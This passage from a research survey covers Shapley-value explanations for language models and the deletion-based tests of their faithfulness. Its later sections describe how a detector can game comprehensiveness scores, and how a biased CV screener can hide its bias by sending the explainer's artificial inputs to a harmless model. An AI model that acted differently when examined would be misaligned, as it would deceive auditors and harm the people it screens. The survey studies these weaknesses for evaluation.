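The effect can be large. In "not bad film", a parser would probably put "film" at the top, "bad" below it and "not" below "bad". "Bad" can then join only the empty coalition or "film", so the program never tests what it does when "not" is already there. With the earlier classifier's probabilities as outputs, "bad" has an effect of −0.40 both times, which is therefore its score. "Not" contributes −0.10, −0.10 and 0.70, for an average score of 0.17, and "film" scores 0. The scores add up to −0.23, although the complete phrase raised the probability by 0.30.

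Amara and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with prompts of 5 to 15 tokens. They kept the half of the words with the highest scores and measured how far the probabilities of the model's ten likeliest next tokens moved, so lower is better. These are the results for a set of short sentences with and without negation:

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.57 | 0.50 |
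| Permutation sampling | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.50 | 0.27 |

SyntaxShap was ahead on Mistral and slightly behind on GPT-2. But on Mistral, permutation sampling did worse than random scores on this dataset and both others, even though it did well on GPT-2. This strange result makes the Mistral comparison hard to interpret.

Amara and colleagues also examined 22 cases where Mistral ignored a negation, for example by completing "A father is not a" with "father". A person would expect the negation to have a low score, since the model seems to have overlooked it. But SyntaxShap ranked it first in more than 80% of the cases. They conclude that the model reasons differently from people, but SyntaxShap's explanations could equally be wrong.

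### Long prompts and TextGenSHAP

Enouen and colleagues treat generation as an election, so they don't have to choose a reply in advance. Each input token is a voter, and each reply that the model produces for some coalition of tokens is a candidate. If adding a token changes the reply from "1912" to "1915", that token gets credit for "1915". Each reply therefore has its own set of token scores. The method doesn't need probabilities for replies that never appear, because it doesn't score them.

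A token gets credit for producing a reply but no penalty for preventing one, so the credits need not sum to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one. In the example about Australia, the one-word reply "Canberra" appears only when "Australia" and "capital" are present without "please". With ordinary Shapley weights, "Australia" and "capital" each get ⅙ for that reply, and "please" gets 0 rather than −⅓. The credits total ⅓, although neither the full prompt nor the empty one produces the reply.

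To save time, the program first scores whole documents, then the sentences in the important documents, then the words in the important sentences. Most shortened prompts lead to a reply the model has already given, so the program also stores earlier replies in a tree and checks all of them in a single pass. It generates a reply token by token only if none of the stored ones matches, and then adds the new reply to the tree. Checking stored replies does not change the results, but it requires control over how the model runs, so it can't be used through an ordinary chat service.

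Enouen and colleagues report that these techniques cut the time needed to compute word scores from hours to minutes, and document scores to seconds. They use the document scores to choose better passages for the model to read, which improves its answers. This result is useful evidence about retrieval, but a score can help select passages without describing exactly how the model used them.

### Random replies and the axioms

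Shapley's proof assumes that each coalition has one fixed value. Naudot and colleagues asked which axioms still hold if the program generates a new random reply every time it needs a coalition's value, v(S). They compared this with three alternatives. One caches the first value for each coalition and reuses it. Another slides a window along the features and calculates Shapley values within it, keeping all features outside it present. The simplest deletes each feature once.

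| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Replies for 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reply each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Cached replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Window of three features | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Delete each feature once | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Efficiency fails because the values of partial prompts no longer cancel. With two words, half the value of the first word alone is added to that word's score and subtracted from the other's. If the program draws 0.60 for one calculation and 0.50 for the other, the sum of the scores is off by half the difference, 0.05. The error averages out over many runs, so the expected scores still add up to the expected change in v.

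(The paper's counterexample for the sliding window ignores the features outside the window, contrary to its own algorithm. Done correctly, the four features score 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.50 instead of 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 and 0. The correct scores still violate both efficiency and symmetry.)

The "yes" entries are weaker than they look. The dummy axiom guarantees a word a score of zero if adding it never changes the measured value, but when replies are random, adding even an irrelevant word almost always changes that value. If the values for a three-word prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, a word with no real effect will typically score about 0.04 above or below zero. Caching does not change this error, because each coalition enters a given word's score only once. It restores efficiency and saves calls, but the scores still describe one particular set of random replies.

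Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is. The alternative is to average several replies for each coalition. Averaging four replies halves the noise but takes four times as many model calls. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model picks the most likely token each time, removes most of the randomness, but the explanation then applies to a setting that many users don't have.

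They tried the methods on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, asking it to name a disease from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms and treating each symptom as a feature. Scores from cached replies were closest to those from fresh replies, and scores from single deletions varied most. But the reference scores were also random, so the comparison measures agreement between methods more than accuracy.

### SPEX and interactions in long texts

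In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores but don't show that the two words interact. A 1,000-word text has almost 500,000 pairs of words and more than 160 million groups of three, too many to test one by one.

Kang and colleagues make the search possible by rewriting the value function as a sum called its Fourier transform:

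v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

The sum runs over every group of words T, and F(T) is a fixed coefficient for that group. The coefficient is added if S contains an even number of the words in T and subtracted if it contains an odd number. For "not bad film", only three of the eight coefficients are nonzero: 0.45 for the empty group, −0.15 for "not", and 0.20 for "not" and "bad" together. For the complete phrase, the sum is 0.45 − (−0.15) + 0.20 = 0.80, which is the correct value.

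Butler and colleagues give a formula for getting Shapley values from these coefficients:

φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(T)/|T|

This sum includes only the groups that contain word i and have an odd number of members. "Not" gets −2 × (−0.15) = 0.30 and "bad" gets 0, the usual values. The coefficient of 0.20 belongs to a group of two, so it does not contribute to the Shapley values.

SPEX assumes that longer texts are similar: a small number of coefficients, each for a small group of words, account for nearly all of the model's behaviour. Researchers call this sparsity. The program still has to find those few coefficients among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. It does so in three steps:

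1. It chooses the coalitions so that all the coefficients fall into 256 bins and the model's outputs reveal the total in each bin. If the sparsity assumption holds, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the measurements with some words switched from present to absent, or the reverse. Switching one word reverses a coefficient's sign if the word belongs to its group. Testing 1,000 words separately would take 1,000 rounds, so SPEX switches combinations taken from an error-correcting code, which engineers designed for recovering messages from noisy signals. This needs about 50 rounds.
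3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins, which may leave more bins with only one.

Kang and colleagues use three independent sets of bins, so explaining a text of 1,000 words takes roughly 3 × 256 × 50 = 38,400 calls to the model. This is far fewer than the number of possible interactions, but still a lot for one explanation.

The SPEX experiments used film reviews with DistilBERT and two question-answering datasets with Llama 3.2 3B. For each text, they measured how well the explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random coalitions, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that score single words.

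This test puts Shapley values at a disadvantage. The exact Shapley values for "not bad film" have an R² of −0.28, worse than always predicting the average. The best set of single-word scores reaches 0.36, and adding the one interaction raises R² to 1. A low R² for SHAP can therefore come from the additive form and the Shapley weighting, even if the program estimated every score perfectly. Random coalitions also leave out about half the words, so the test mostly measures behaviour on badly damaged text.

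An altered trolley problem that Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini shows what interactions can add. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull it. SHAP gave the lowest scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised the standard puzzle. Rewording the question without those four words would test this directly.

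### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of calls by using the fact that interactions tend to be hierarchical. If a group of three words has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it usually do too. They took the groups with the largest coefficients and calculated how often removing one word from a group left another of these groups. For sentiment analysis and image captioning, the average was above 80%. "Not bad film" scores 83%, because "not" has a coefficient of its own and "bad" doesn't.

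Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, learn this kind of pattern well. Like RegressionMSR, ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs for sampled coalitions, but it then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. ProxySPEX needed around a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to produce equally accurate explanations. For 100 features, SPEX takes about 20,000 calls, while Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with about 1,300 to 5,300.

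On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear regression that sets most word scores to zero. It ran about three times faster than SPEX with DistilBERT and five times faster with a larger model for images and text, though these speedups were smaller than the reduction in model calls. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees do badly when interactions are not hierarchical. The trees might easily miss a password that works only when all its parts are present, since the parts have little effect separately.

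### Retrieved documents

When a chatbot answers from retrieved documents, users may want to know which document an answer came from. HotpotQA, a dataset used in the SPEX experiments, has questions that require combining facts from several sentences, and people have marked the sentences needed. In one 128-sentence example, Kang and colleagues found that the strongest three-way interaction was among the three marked sentences. Single-sentence scores could have ranked all three highly but would not have shown that the model's answer depended on the combination.

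A document's score is harder to interpret if the model can already produce the answer without the document. Suppose a document raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.90, for a score of 0.80. If the model had learned the same fact in training, the probability without the document might be 0.85 and the score only 0.05, even though the document supports the answer equally well.

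In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested context attribution on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. They further trained a copy of each model on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They gave the models 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from documents outside it. They scored the passages with four attribution methods, including TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar stored examples.

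The rankings changed considerably after the extra training. Agreement between the original and retrained models' rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. Scores generally fell for the three methods that use the probability of the reply, but TokenShapley's scores changed little because it works from the model's internal vectors.

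Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give a useful passage the same score in both models. That depends on what the scores are used for. If the retrained model no longer relies on the passage, a lower score faithfully describes that model. But someone who discards low-scoring documents as irrelevant could lose the evidence needed to check the answer.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages contained material the model had learned in training. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the four methods was designed for this, and the researchers had to add their own rules for converting scores into labels. Varying the cut-off didn't help, though, so the problem probably lies in the scores.

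With Qwen3 32B, the three passages that TokenShapley ranked highest recovered 84% of the improvement that all six provided. Removing those three lost only 24% of the improvement, because the other three contained much of the same information.

### Images and prior knowledge

A similar problem occurs when a model answers questions about pictures. It may call a banana yellow even when the picture shows another colour, because the text it learned from suggests that bananas are yellow. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a value function that measures how close the model's answer probabilities are to those it gives without the image. A word or part of the picture gets a positive score if it moves the probabilities towards the text-only ones, and a negative score if it moves them away.

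They combined these scores into one number for each question and tested it on nine models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL. On pictures chosen to contradict common sense, the number distinguished wrong answers from right ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.835 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On two more ordinary sets of questions, the AUROC for Qwen3-VL 8B was only about 0.64 and 0.63. The first result is stronger partly because the text-only answer is usually wrong for pictures that defy common sense, so an answer close to it is likely to be wrong too.

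Their estimator, Seq2SHAP, is an amortized model that needs access to the image model's internal vectors, which it uses as input. It took 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions, and the two methods' combined numbers had a correlation of about 0.99. KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions was slightly closer to the reference but took 3.3 seconds. A high correlation for the combined number doesn't guarantee that the scores of individual words are equally accurate.

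### Instructions for agents

Developers give tool-using agents written procedures called skills, such as one for filling in an offer letter. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the steps of a skill as players and defines v(S) as the share of test tasks the agent completes when the skill contains only the steps in S. This value function needs no token probabilities or text comparisons. Unlike the others, it measures whether a step helps the agent succeed, not whether the step affects what the agent writes.

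Liu and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for three skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps by running every possible version of each skill on three tasks, for 10,752 runs in total. In a scheduling skill, one of the most useful steps was a piece of code specifying when the agent should consider moving a job to a different machine, which scored 0.12. A background remark in the offer-letter skill about spell-checking and Word's file structure scored −0.02. They conclude that useful steps connect a situation to a decision, while less useful ones tend to give facts without instructions.

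The small scores are uncertain. With three tasks, one different outcome changes v(S) by ⅓. If one task turned out differently with the complete skill, every step's score in a ten-step skill would therefore change by 0.03, more than the score of the remark about Word. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes such changes less likely but may not eliminate them.

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked steps and found that success fell faster than when they used simpler rankings. They averaged success over all the versions without those steps, using the same runs that had produced the Shapley values. The result therefore shows that the scores summarise those runs well, but not that the ranking would hold on new tasks.

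For longer skills, Liu and colleagues developed a sampling method that prioritizes versions differing by one step from many versions already tested, so each new run provides several comparisons. In a ten-step skill, 99 versions gave 206 comparisons, while ordinary permutation sampling gave 130, some of them duplicates. The method had lower errors than other estimators with the same number of versions, but its scores are biased because it is designed to sample some kinds of comparison more than others. They also warn that if every step depends on the one before, removing any step breaks the whole procedure, so a high score may mean only that the step is part of the chain.

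### Comparing an answer with its stated reasons

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduces CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values to examine the explanations language models give for their own answers. CC-SHAP calculates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher number means the model relied on the input more similarly in both cases. The method works for explanations written after an answer and for step-by-step reasoning written before it, and it doesn't require labeled data or edits to the inputs. In one set of results for step-by-step reasoning, the averages over 100 examples ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so the two sets of contributions had little in common.

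CC-SHAP tests consistency, which is not the same as faithfulness. When Claude added 36 and 59, its answer and its false explanation that it carried the 1 both depended on those two numbers. CC-SHAP could give that explanation a high score because it compares which tokens mattered and doesn't check whether the explanation correctly describes what the model did with them. An accurate explanation could also get a low score, because writing several grammatical sentences requires different information from choosing one answer and may therefore draw on the prompt differently. Noisy Shapley values or an unsuitable baseline would also make the comparison less reliable.

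## Tests that delete or mask words

CC-SHAP compares two sets of word scores, so it can't be used to check whether either set describes the model. The most common way to do that is to remove the highest-scoring words from a text and run the model again. If the scores are faithful, removing these words should change the prediction more than removing the same number at random. The test is simple to run and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the explanation looks right. Its main weakness is that removing words leaves broken sentences, which the model may treat quite differently from ordinary text.

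### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual definitions come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the words that an explanation picks out. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

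sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the chosen words. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that those words are enough to restore most of the prediction. The classifier from the earlier sections, which gives "not bad film" a 0.80 probability of being positive, produces these values:

| Words in the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
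|---|---|---|
| not | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| film | 0 | 0.30 |
| not, bad | 0.30 | 0 |

"Not" has the highest comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves "bad film", which the classifier scores at 0.10. Adding "bad" to the explanation lowers comprehensiveness to 0.30, since the classifier returns 0.50 when both words are missing. Yet "not bad" is the better explanation of the phrase, as its perfect sufficiency suggests. Sufficiency can also mislead, because "film" scores better than "not" or "bad" even though it never affects the output. The classifier's output for "film" alone is closer to 0.80 than its output for "not" or "bad" alone.

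Most explanation methods score every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average length of the passages that people marked or average over several cut-offs. For the second option, they remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn:

AOPC = (1/6) × Σ [m(x) − m(x without the top tokens)]

The sum has six terms because it includes the case where nothing is removed, which adds zero. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The curve plots the model's probability against the share of tokens removed. If the five removals lower the probability by 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, the AOPC is 0.90/6 = 0.15.

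A program can test a ranking of the words in "not bad film" by removing them one at a time. The Shapley values put "not" first and leave "bad" and "film" tied at zero. Removing "not", then "bad", then "film" leaves the probability 0.70, 0.30 and 0.30 below its original value, and the average of these drops and the initial zero is 0.325. If "film" is removed before "bad", the drops are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30, and the average rises to 0.425. The test therefore gives a higher score to a ranking that puts the irrelevant word "film" above "bad", because "bad" without "not" keeps the probability low until it is removed.

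### The first comparisons

DeYoung and colleagues tested attention weights, gradients, LIME and random scores, but not SHAP. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On film reviews it scored 0.187, against 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention agreed best with the passages people had marked in those reviews, even though LIME did better on the deletion test. DeYoung and colleagues presented their measures as a starting point, without claiming they were the best available.

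Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, did include a Shapley method, the permutation sampling described earlier. They masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest scores, and measured how well the classifier still performed. The result is the area under that performance curve, so lower is better. These are the figures for BERT:

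| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient × input, vector length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, vector mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

Shapley sampling was worse than random on film reviews and only slightly better on tweets. Its result for sentence pairs is identical to the random one, including the standard deviation, possibly because of a copying error. It did somewhat better on a recurrent network, beating random scores on all three datasets, but the best gradient method was well ahead there too. For BERT, Shapley sampling also took about 330 times as much computation as gradients on sentence pairs and about 4,500 times as much on film reviews.

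The last two rows of the table use the same gradients. Each token's gradient is a vector, and the rows differ only in how the program turns it into one number. Taking the vector's length gave some of the best results in the study, while averaging its entries gave results close to random, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. A comparison of gradients with Shapley values can therefore depend on this choice, which many readers would not notice.

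The film-review column is also very noisy. The test set had 199 reviews, and the standard deviations for the table's four explanation methods were between 9 and 14 points across five BERT models with different random seeds. No method clearly beat random scores on that task.

### Conflicting results for SHAP

SHAP did much better in experiments by Eggen and colleagues, who compared it with their own attention-based methods. They used BERT classifiers and masked the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The last row of this table shows their most successful method, which combines attention weights from BERT's classification token with gradients.

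| Method | SST-2 film sentences: compr. | SST-2: suff. | IMDb reviews: compr. | IMDb: suff. | AG News: compr. | AG News: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |
| Attention and gradients | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |

SHAP did far better than random scores in every case, and the attention method clearly beat it only on comprehensiveness for IMDb. Eggen and colleagues also kept only the top 20% of tokens in each IMDb review and masked the rest. The classifier's labels then matched its original ones with an F1 of 0.859 when the tokens were selected using SHAP, compared with 0.570 when they were selected at random.

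For sentences of at most 15 tokens, they could also calculate exact Shapley values, which had a comprehensiveness of 0.215, compared with 0.216 for SHAP's estimates. By this measure, estimation error made no visible difference on short sentences.

SHAP may have lost its lead on IMDb because Eggen and colleagues ranked tokens by the absolute value of their scores. In a mixed review, SHAP can give a large negative score to a word that counts against the label. The program then masks that word early, which makes the model more confident. The attention method has no negative scores, so it avoids this penalty. The ranking can't be the whole explanation, since SHAP had the better sufficiency on the same reviews.

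*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. It ranks nine explanation methods on ten measures of faithfulness and averages the ranks, so the best possible result is 1. Occlusion, the simplest method in this table, removes one token at a time and records the change.

| Method | IMDb, recurrent network | IMDb, transformer | AG News, recurrent network | AG News, transformer |
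|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| GradientSHAP | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

KernelSHAP did worse than GradientSHAP on three of the four tasks and slightly better on the fourth. The most likely cause is its small number of samples. According to an appendix, it used only ten per text, although the IMDb transformer read up to 200 tokens, and ten data points cannot determine 200 regression coefficients. Yang and colleagues had found that even 200 coalitions gave very unstable rankings, so these results are weak evidence about Shapley values.

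The models also differ. Guo and colleagues explained recurrent networks and plain transformers, while Eggen and colleagues explained BERT, which is pretrained largely by filling in masked words. A model trained on many mask tokens may respond to them more sensibly, which would help both SHAP and the test.

The average ranks hide contradictions between the ten measures. On the IMDb transformer, KernelSHAP came first on insertion, which starts from an uninformative text and adds the highest-scoring tokens first. It came last on deletion, which removes those tokens from the full text. The methods' insertion scores differed little, ranging from 0.760 to 0.819, while their deletion scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.189 to 0.655. Averaging the ranks gives KernelSHAP's 0.002 lead on insertion as much weight as its poor result on deletion.

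Some of the measures also repeat one another. Deletion, region perturbation and IROF all remove tokens in order from the highest score to the lowest. Deletion averages the probability that remains, and region perturbation averages the probability lost, so the two add up to about 0.94 or 0.95 for every method on the IMDb transformer. IROF expresses much the same thing as a ratio, so counting all three measures separately counts a single result three times.

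DeepFaith came first or joint first on all four text tasks. It is a neural network that learns to produce explanations. Guo and colleagues chose its training examples using the same ten measures, and also trained it to make its scores match the effects of removing tokens. Its lead is therefore good evidence that a program can learn to do well on the tests. Guo and colleagues treat an explanation that is optimal on these measures as a substitute for a known correct answer, which is reasonable only if the measures capture faithfulness.

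### Gaming the test

A program can do well on these tests without improving any explanation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a detector to an ordinary classifier. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) The detector, a second BERT model, learns to distinguish between a complete text, the highlighted words alone, and the text without those words. It can do this because the last two look very unlike normal writing.

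The combined system then works as follows:

1. If the input is a complete text, it returns the original classifier's answer.
2. If the input contains only highlighted words, it gives the expected label a probability of 1.
3. If the highlighted words are missing, it gives that label a probability of 0.

The predictions and explanations for complete texts stay the same, but the comprehensiveness scores change dramatically:

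| Explanation | Film reviews: before | Film reviews: after | Yes/no questions: before | Yes/no questions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, random highlights scored 0.65 on film reviews, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. The scores were below the maximum mainly because the detector sometimes made mistakes.

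The experiment shows that a classifier's behaviour on real text does not determine its comprehensiveness scores. Two classifiers can agree on every complete review and still get very different scores for the same highlighted words. This does not prove that published scores are wrong, because nobody trains a normal classifier this way.

Even a classifier that was not built to game these tests must make a prediction when words are missing. Hsia and colleagues found that their film-review classifier's average confidence was 77.7% after they removed the 10% of tokens ranked most important, and 85.8% when they kept only those tokens. The first figure could mean that the explanations missed important words, or that the reviews contained plenty of other evidence. When confidence falls sharply, the cause could be the loss of important words or the unnaturalness of the remaining text.

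### Training on masked text

Hase and others suggested in 2021 that developers add randomly masked copies of the training texts, so that the model learns to handle gaps. Its confidence is then less likely to drop only because masked text is unfamiliar. But a developer who wants to explain an existing classifier would have to retrain it, and the new classifier might rely on different words.

A random mask also differs from the mask in a deletion test, which removes the words that matter most. A training set might contain many reviews missing a tenth of their words, but few missing every opinion word and no others. Random masking therefore reduces the mismatch but may not eliminate it.

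Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and has it predict the label from only the highlighted words. Its inventors wanted to catch systems that encode the label in their choice of words, for example by highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. A reader learns nothing about the review from either mark, but a second model could learn the code. Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the label that still got the best possible scores. Even when a system doesn't encode the label this way, EVAL-X tests whether the highlighted words support the label, and gives little evidence about whether the original model used them.

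### Retraining after removal

Hooker and others proposed a different fix, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the highest-scoring features from all the training and test examples, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on incomplete examples, the incomplete test examples resemble its training data. If its accuracy falls sharply, the missing features held information that the remaining features could not replace.

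Deleting high-scoring words and retraining the classifier tests the data as much as the explanation. Suppose every good review in a collection contains both "superb" and "excellent", and a classifier uses only "superb". A faithful explanation would give "superb" a high score. But after "superb" is deleted from every review, a new classifier can learn to use "excellent" and be just as accurate, so the faithful explanation fails the test. Hsia and colleagues object, for a similar reason, that the retrained model is no longer the one being explained.

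Recursive ROAR, which Madsen and others developed for text in 2021, deals with redundant words by working in rounds. It removes some words, retrains the model, calculates new scores for the retrained model and uses them to choose the next words to remove. In the example, the second round would find and remove "excellent", and accuracy would then fall. This is a fairer test of an explanation method, because redundant words no longer keep accuracy high after the method has correctly found an important one. But the result measures the method's performance over a series of models, so a user can't use it to judge whether one explanation of one deployed classifier is right.

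### Comparing different models

Comprehensiveness scores for different classifiers are hard to compare even if masking causes no other problems. If a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.70, removing words can lower it by at most 0.70. The limit is 0.99 for a classifier that starts at 0.99, so an equally good explanation may score higher there.

Suppose a second classifier always gives a probability halfway between 0.50 and the first classifier's output. It gives "not bad film" 0.65 instead of 0.80 and "bad film" 0.30 instead of 0.10. Each word's effect is always half as large, but the words keep the same order of importance. Removing "not", "bad" and "film" in that order gives an average drop of 0.325 for the first classifier and about 0.163 for the second. A researcher who compared these numbers might conclude that the explanation of the second classifier was half as faithful.

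Edin and others proposed a normalised AOPC in 2024 to correct this. It rescales the score between the worst and best results that any order of removal could achieve for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For the first classifier, the six possible orders give averages from 0.175 to 0.425, so the normalised score is (0.325 − 0.175)/0.25 = 0.60. The second classifier also gets 0.60. Twenty words have more than 10¹⁸ possible orders, so for longer texts a program has to search for good and bad orders without trying them all. Normalising removes the effect of a model's confidence, but the test still runs the model on damaged text, and the best order for "not bad film" still puts "film" ahead of "bad".

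### Methods that resemble the test

Occlusion, LIME and most forms of SHAP calculate their scores by removing words and measuring the change in output. A deletion test evaluates scores the same way, which gives these methods an advantage over attention weights, especially if the method and the test use the same mask. Eggen and colleagues, for example, replace absent tokens with a mask token both when they compute exact Shapley values and in their test. They expected SHAP to do well because it uses the model's full output. The measures depend only on outputs, as they note, so an accurate description of what happens inside the model might score poorly.

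Taken to its limit, this approach would make the test uninformative. A program could try many orders of removal and present the one with the largest average drop as the explanation. Because that order was chosen for its score, it would do well on the test whether or not it was meaningful for the complete text.

Methods that remove words have an advantage in these tests, but they don't always score best. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, gradient-based methods usually did better than both Shapley sampling and occlusion, even though the test masked words and the gradient-based methods did not. A method that removes words one way won't necessarily do well when the test removes them another way. This may have contributed to the result, since occlusion replaced each token with zero while the test used a mask token.

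### Making a biased model look fair

Hsia and colleagues manipulated an explanation's score, but Slack and others had already shown in 2020 how to manipulate the explanation itself. Their discriminatory models also rely on a detector, which sends real records to a biased model and the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate to a harmless one.

For a text classifier, the Shapley formula can show how well this hides the bias. Suppose a program screens 200-word CVs. Its biased model gives a certain CV a 0.20 chance of acceptance because it contains the word "women's", while its harmless model would give the CV 0.80 and ignores that word. The detector switches to the harmless model whenever a word is missing. Every coalition except the complete CV then gets the harmless model's value, and the Shapley value of word i is

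φᵢ = φᵢ(harmless) + (0.20 − 0.80)/200

The second term is the same for every word because the two models differ only when all 200 words are present, so the symmetry axiom requires an equal split. "Women's" gets a score of −0.003, which is too small to notice on a plot. This is the exact Shapley value, so more sampling would not change it.

A deletion test would not expose the program either. The complete CV has a 0.80 chance of rejection. Removing any word activates the harmless model and lowers that chance to about 0.20. Even a random explanation would therefore have a comprehensiveness of about 0.60, and the misleading SHAP explanation would look highly faithful.

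An auditor could catch this program by changing "women's" to "men's" and resubmitting the complete CV. The detector would classify the CV as an ordinary document, and the biased model would produce a different answer. This works only if the auditor suspects that word or has time to try many natural substitutions.

### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods often give different results for the same text. In 2021, Neely and others compared attention, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP methods on two kinds of language model, and in most cases none of them agreed. Even methods with "SHAP" in their names can differ widely. On Guo and colleagues' IMDb transformer, removing the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest left an average deletion score of 0.655, compared with 0.210 for GradientSHAP. The two rankings must have been very different, probably in large part because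 KernelSHAP used only ten samples.

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect calculations, because the methods measure different things. These are three exact results for "not bad film":

| Measure | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the word when the other two are present | +0.70 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Shapley value | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the word when no others are present | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0 |

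"Bad" supports the positive label in the first row, has no net effect in the second, and opposes the label in the third. All three rows describe the classifier correctly.

How much two methods disagree also depends on the measure. In 2022, Krishna and others defined several, including the share of top features that two methods have in common and the share that also have the same sign. The first and third rows above have the same top two words by absolute size, so they agree perfectly on the first measure, but each word's sign differs between the rows, so they disagree completely on the second.

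Two explanation methods can agree without being faithful to the model. If both use the same unsuitable mask, for example, they could agree closely and make the same mistake. Neely and others concluded that rank correlation between methods does not measure their quality, since nobody knows which method, if any, is right. Disagreement is more informative, because if two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity and give different answers, at least one estimate must be wrong.

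### Stability under paraphrase

Researchers also commonly expect an explanation to stay roughly the same when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Noise between repeated runs on an identical text can make a method fail this test, so researchers have to measure that noise first. The model can also cause the explanation to change. If a classifier has learned that "not bad" is praise but has rarely seen "not dreadful", it may use the words differently in the two phrases. A faithful explanation should then change too, even if the phrases seem similar to a reader.

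In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of SHAP scores on sentiment classifiers. They calculated the cosine similarity between the scores of texts with the same label, where 1 means the scores have identical proportions and 0 means they are unrelated. They then replaced about 20% of the words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and repeated the calculation.

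| Classifier and test data | Original texts | After synonym changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 film sentences | 0.1097 | 0.0945 |
| BERT, IMDb reviews | 0.1493 | 0.1342 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.1995 | 0.1792 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 0.1893 | 0.1698 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.0061 | 0.0053 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.0117 | 0.0099 |

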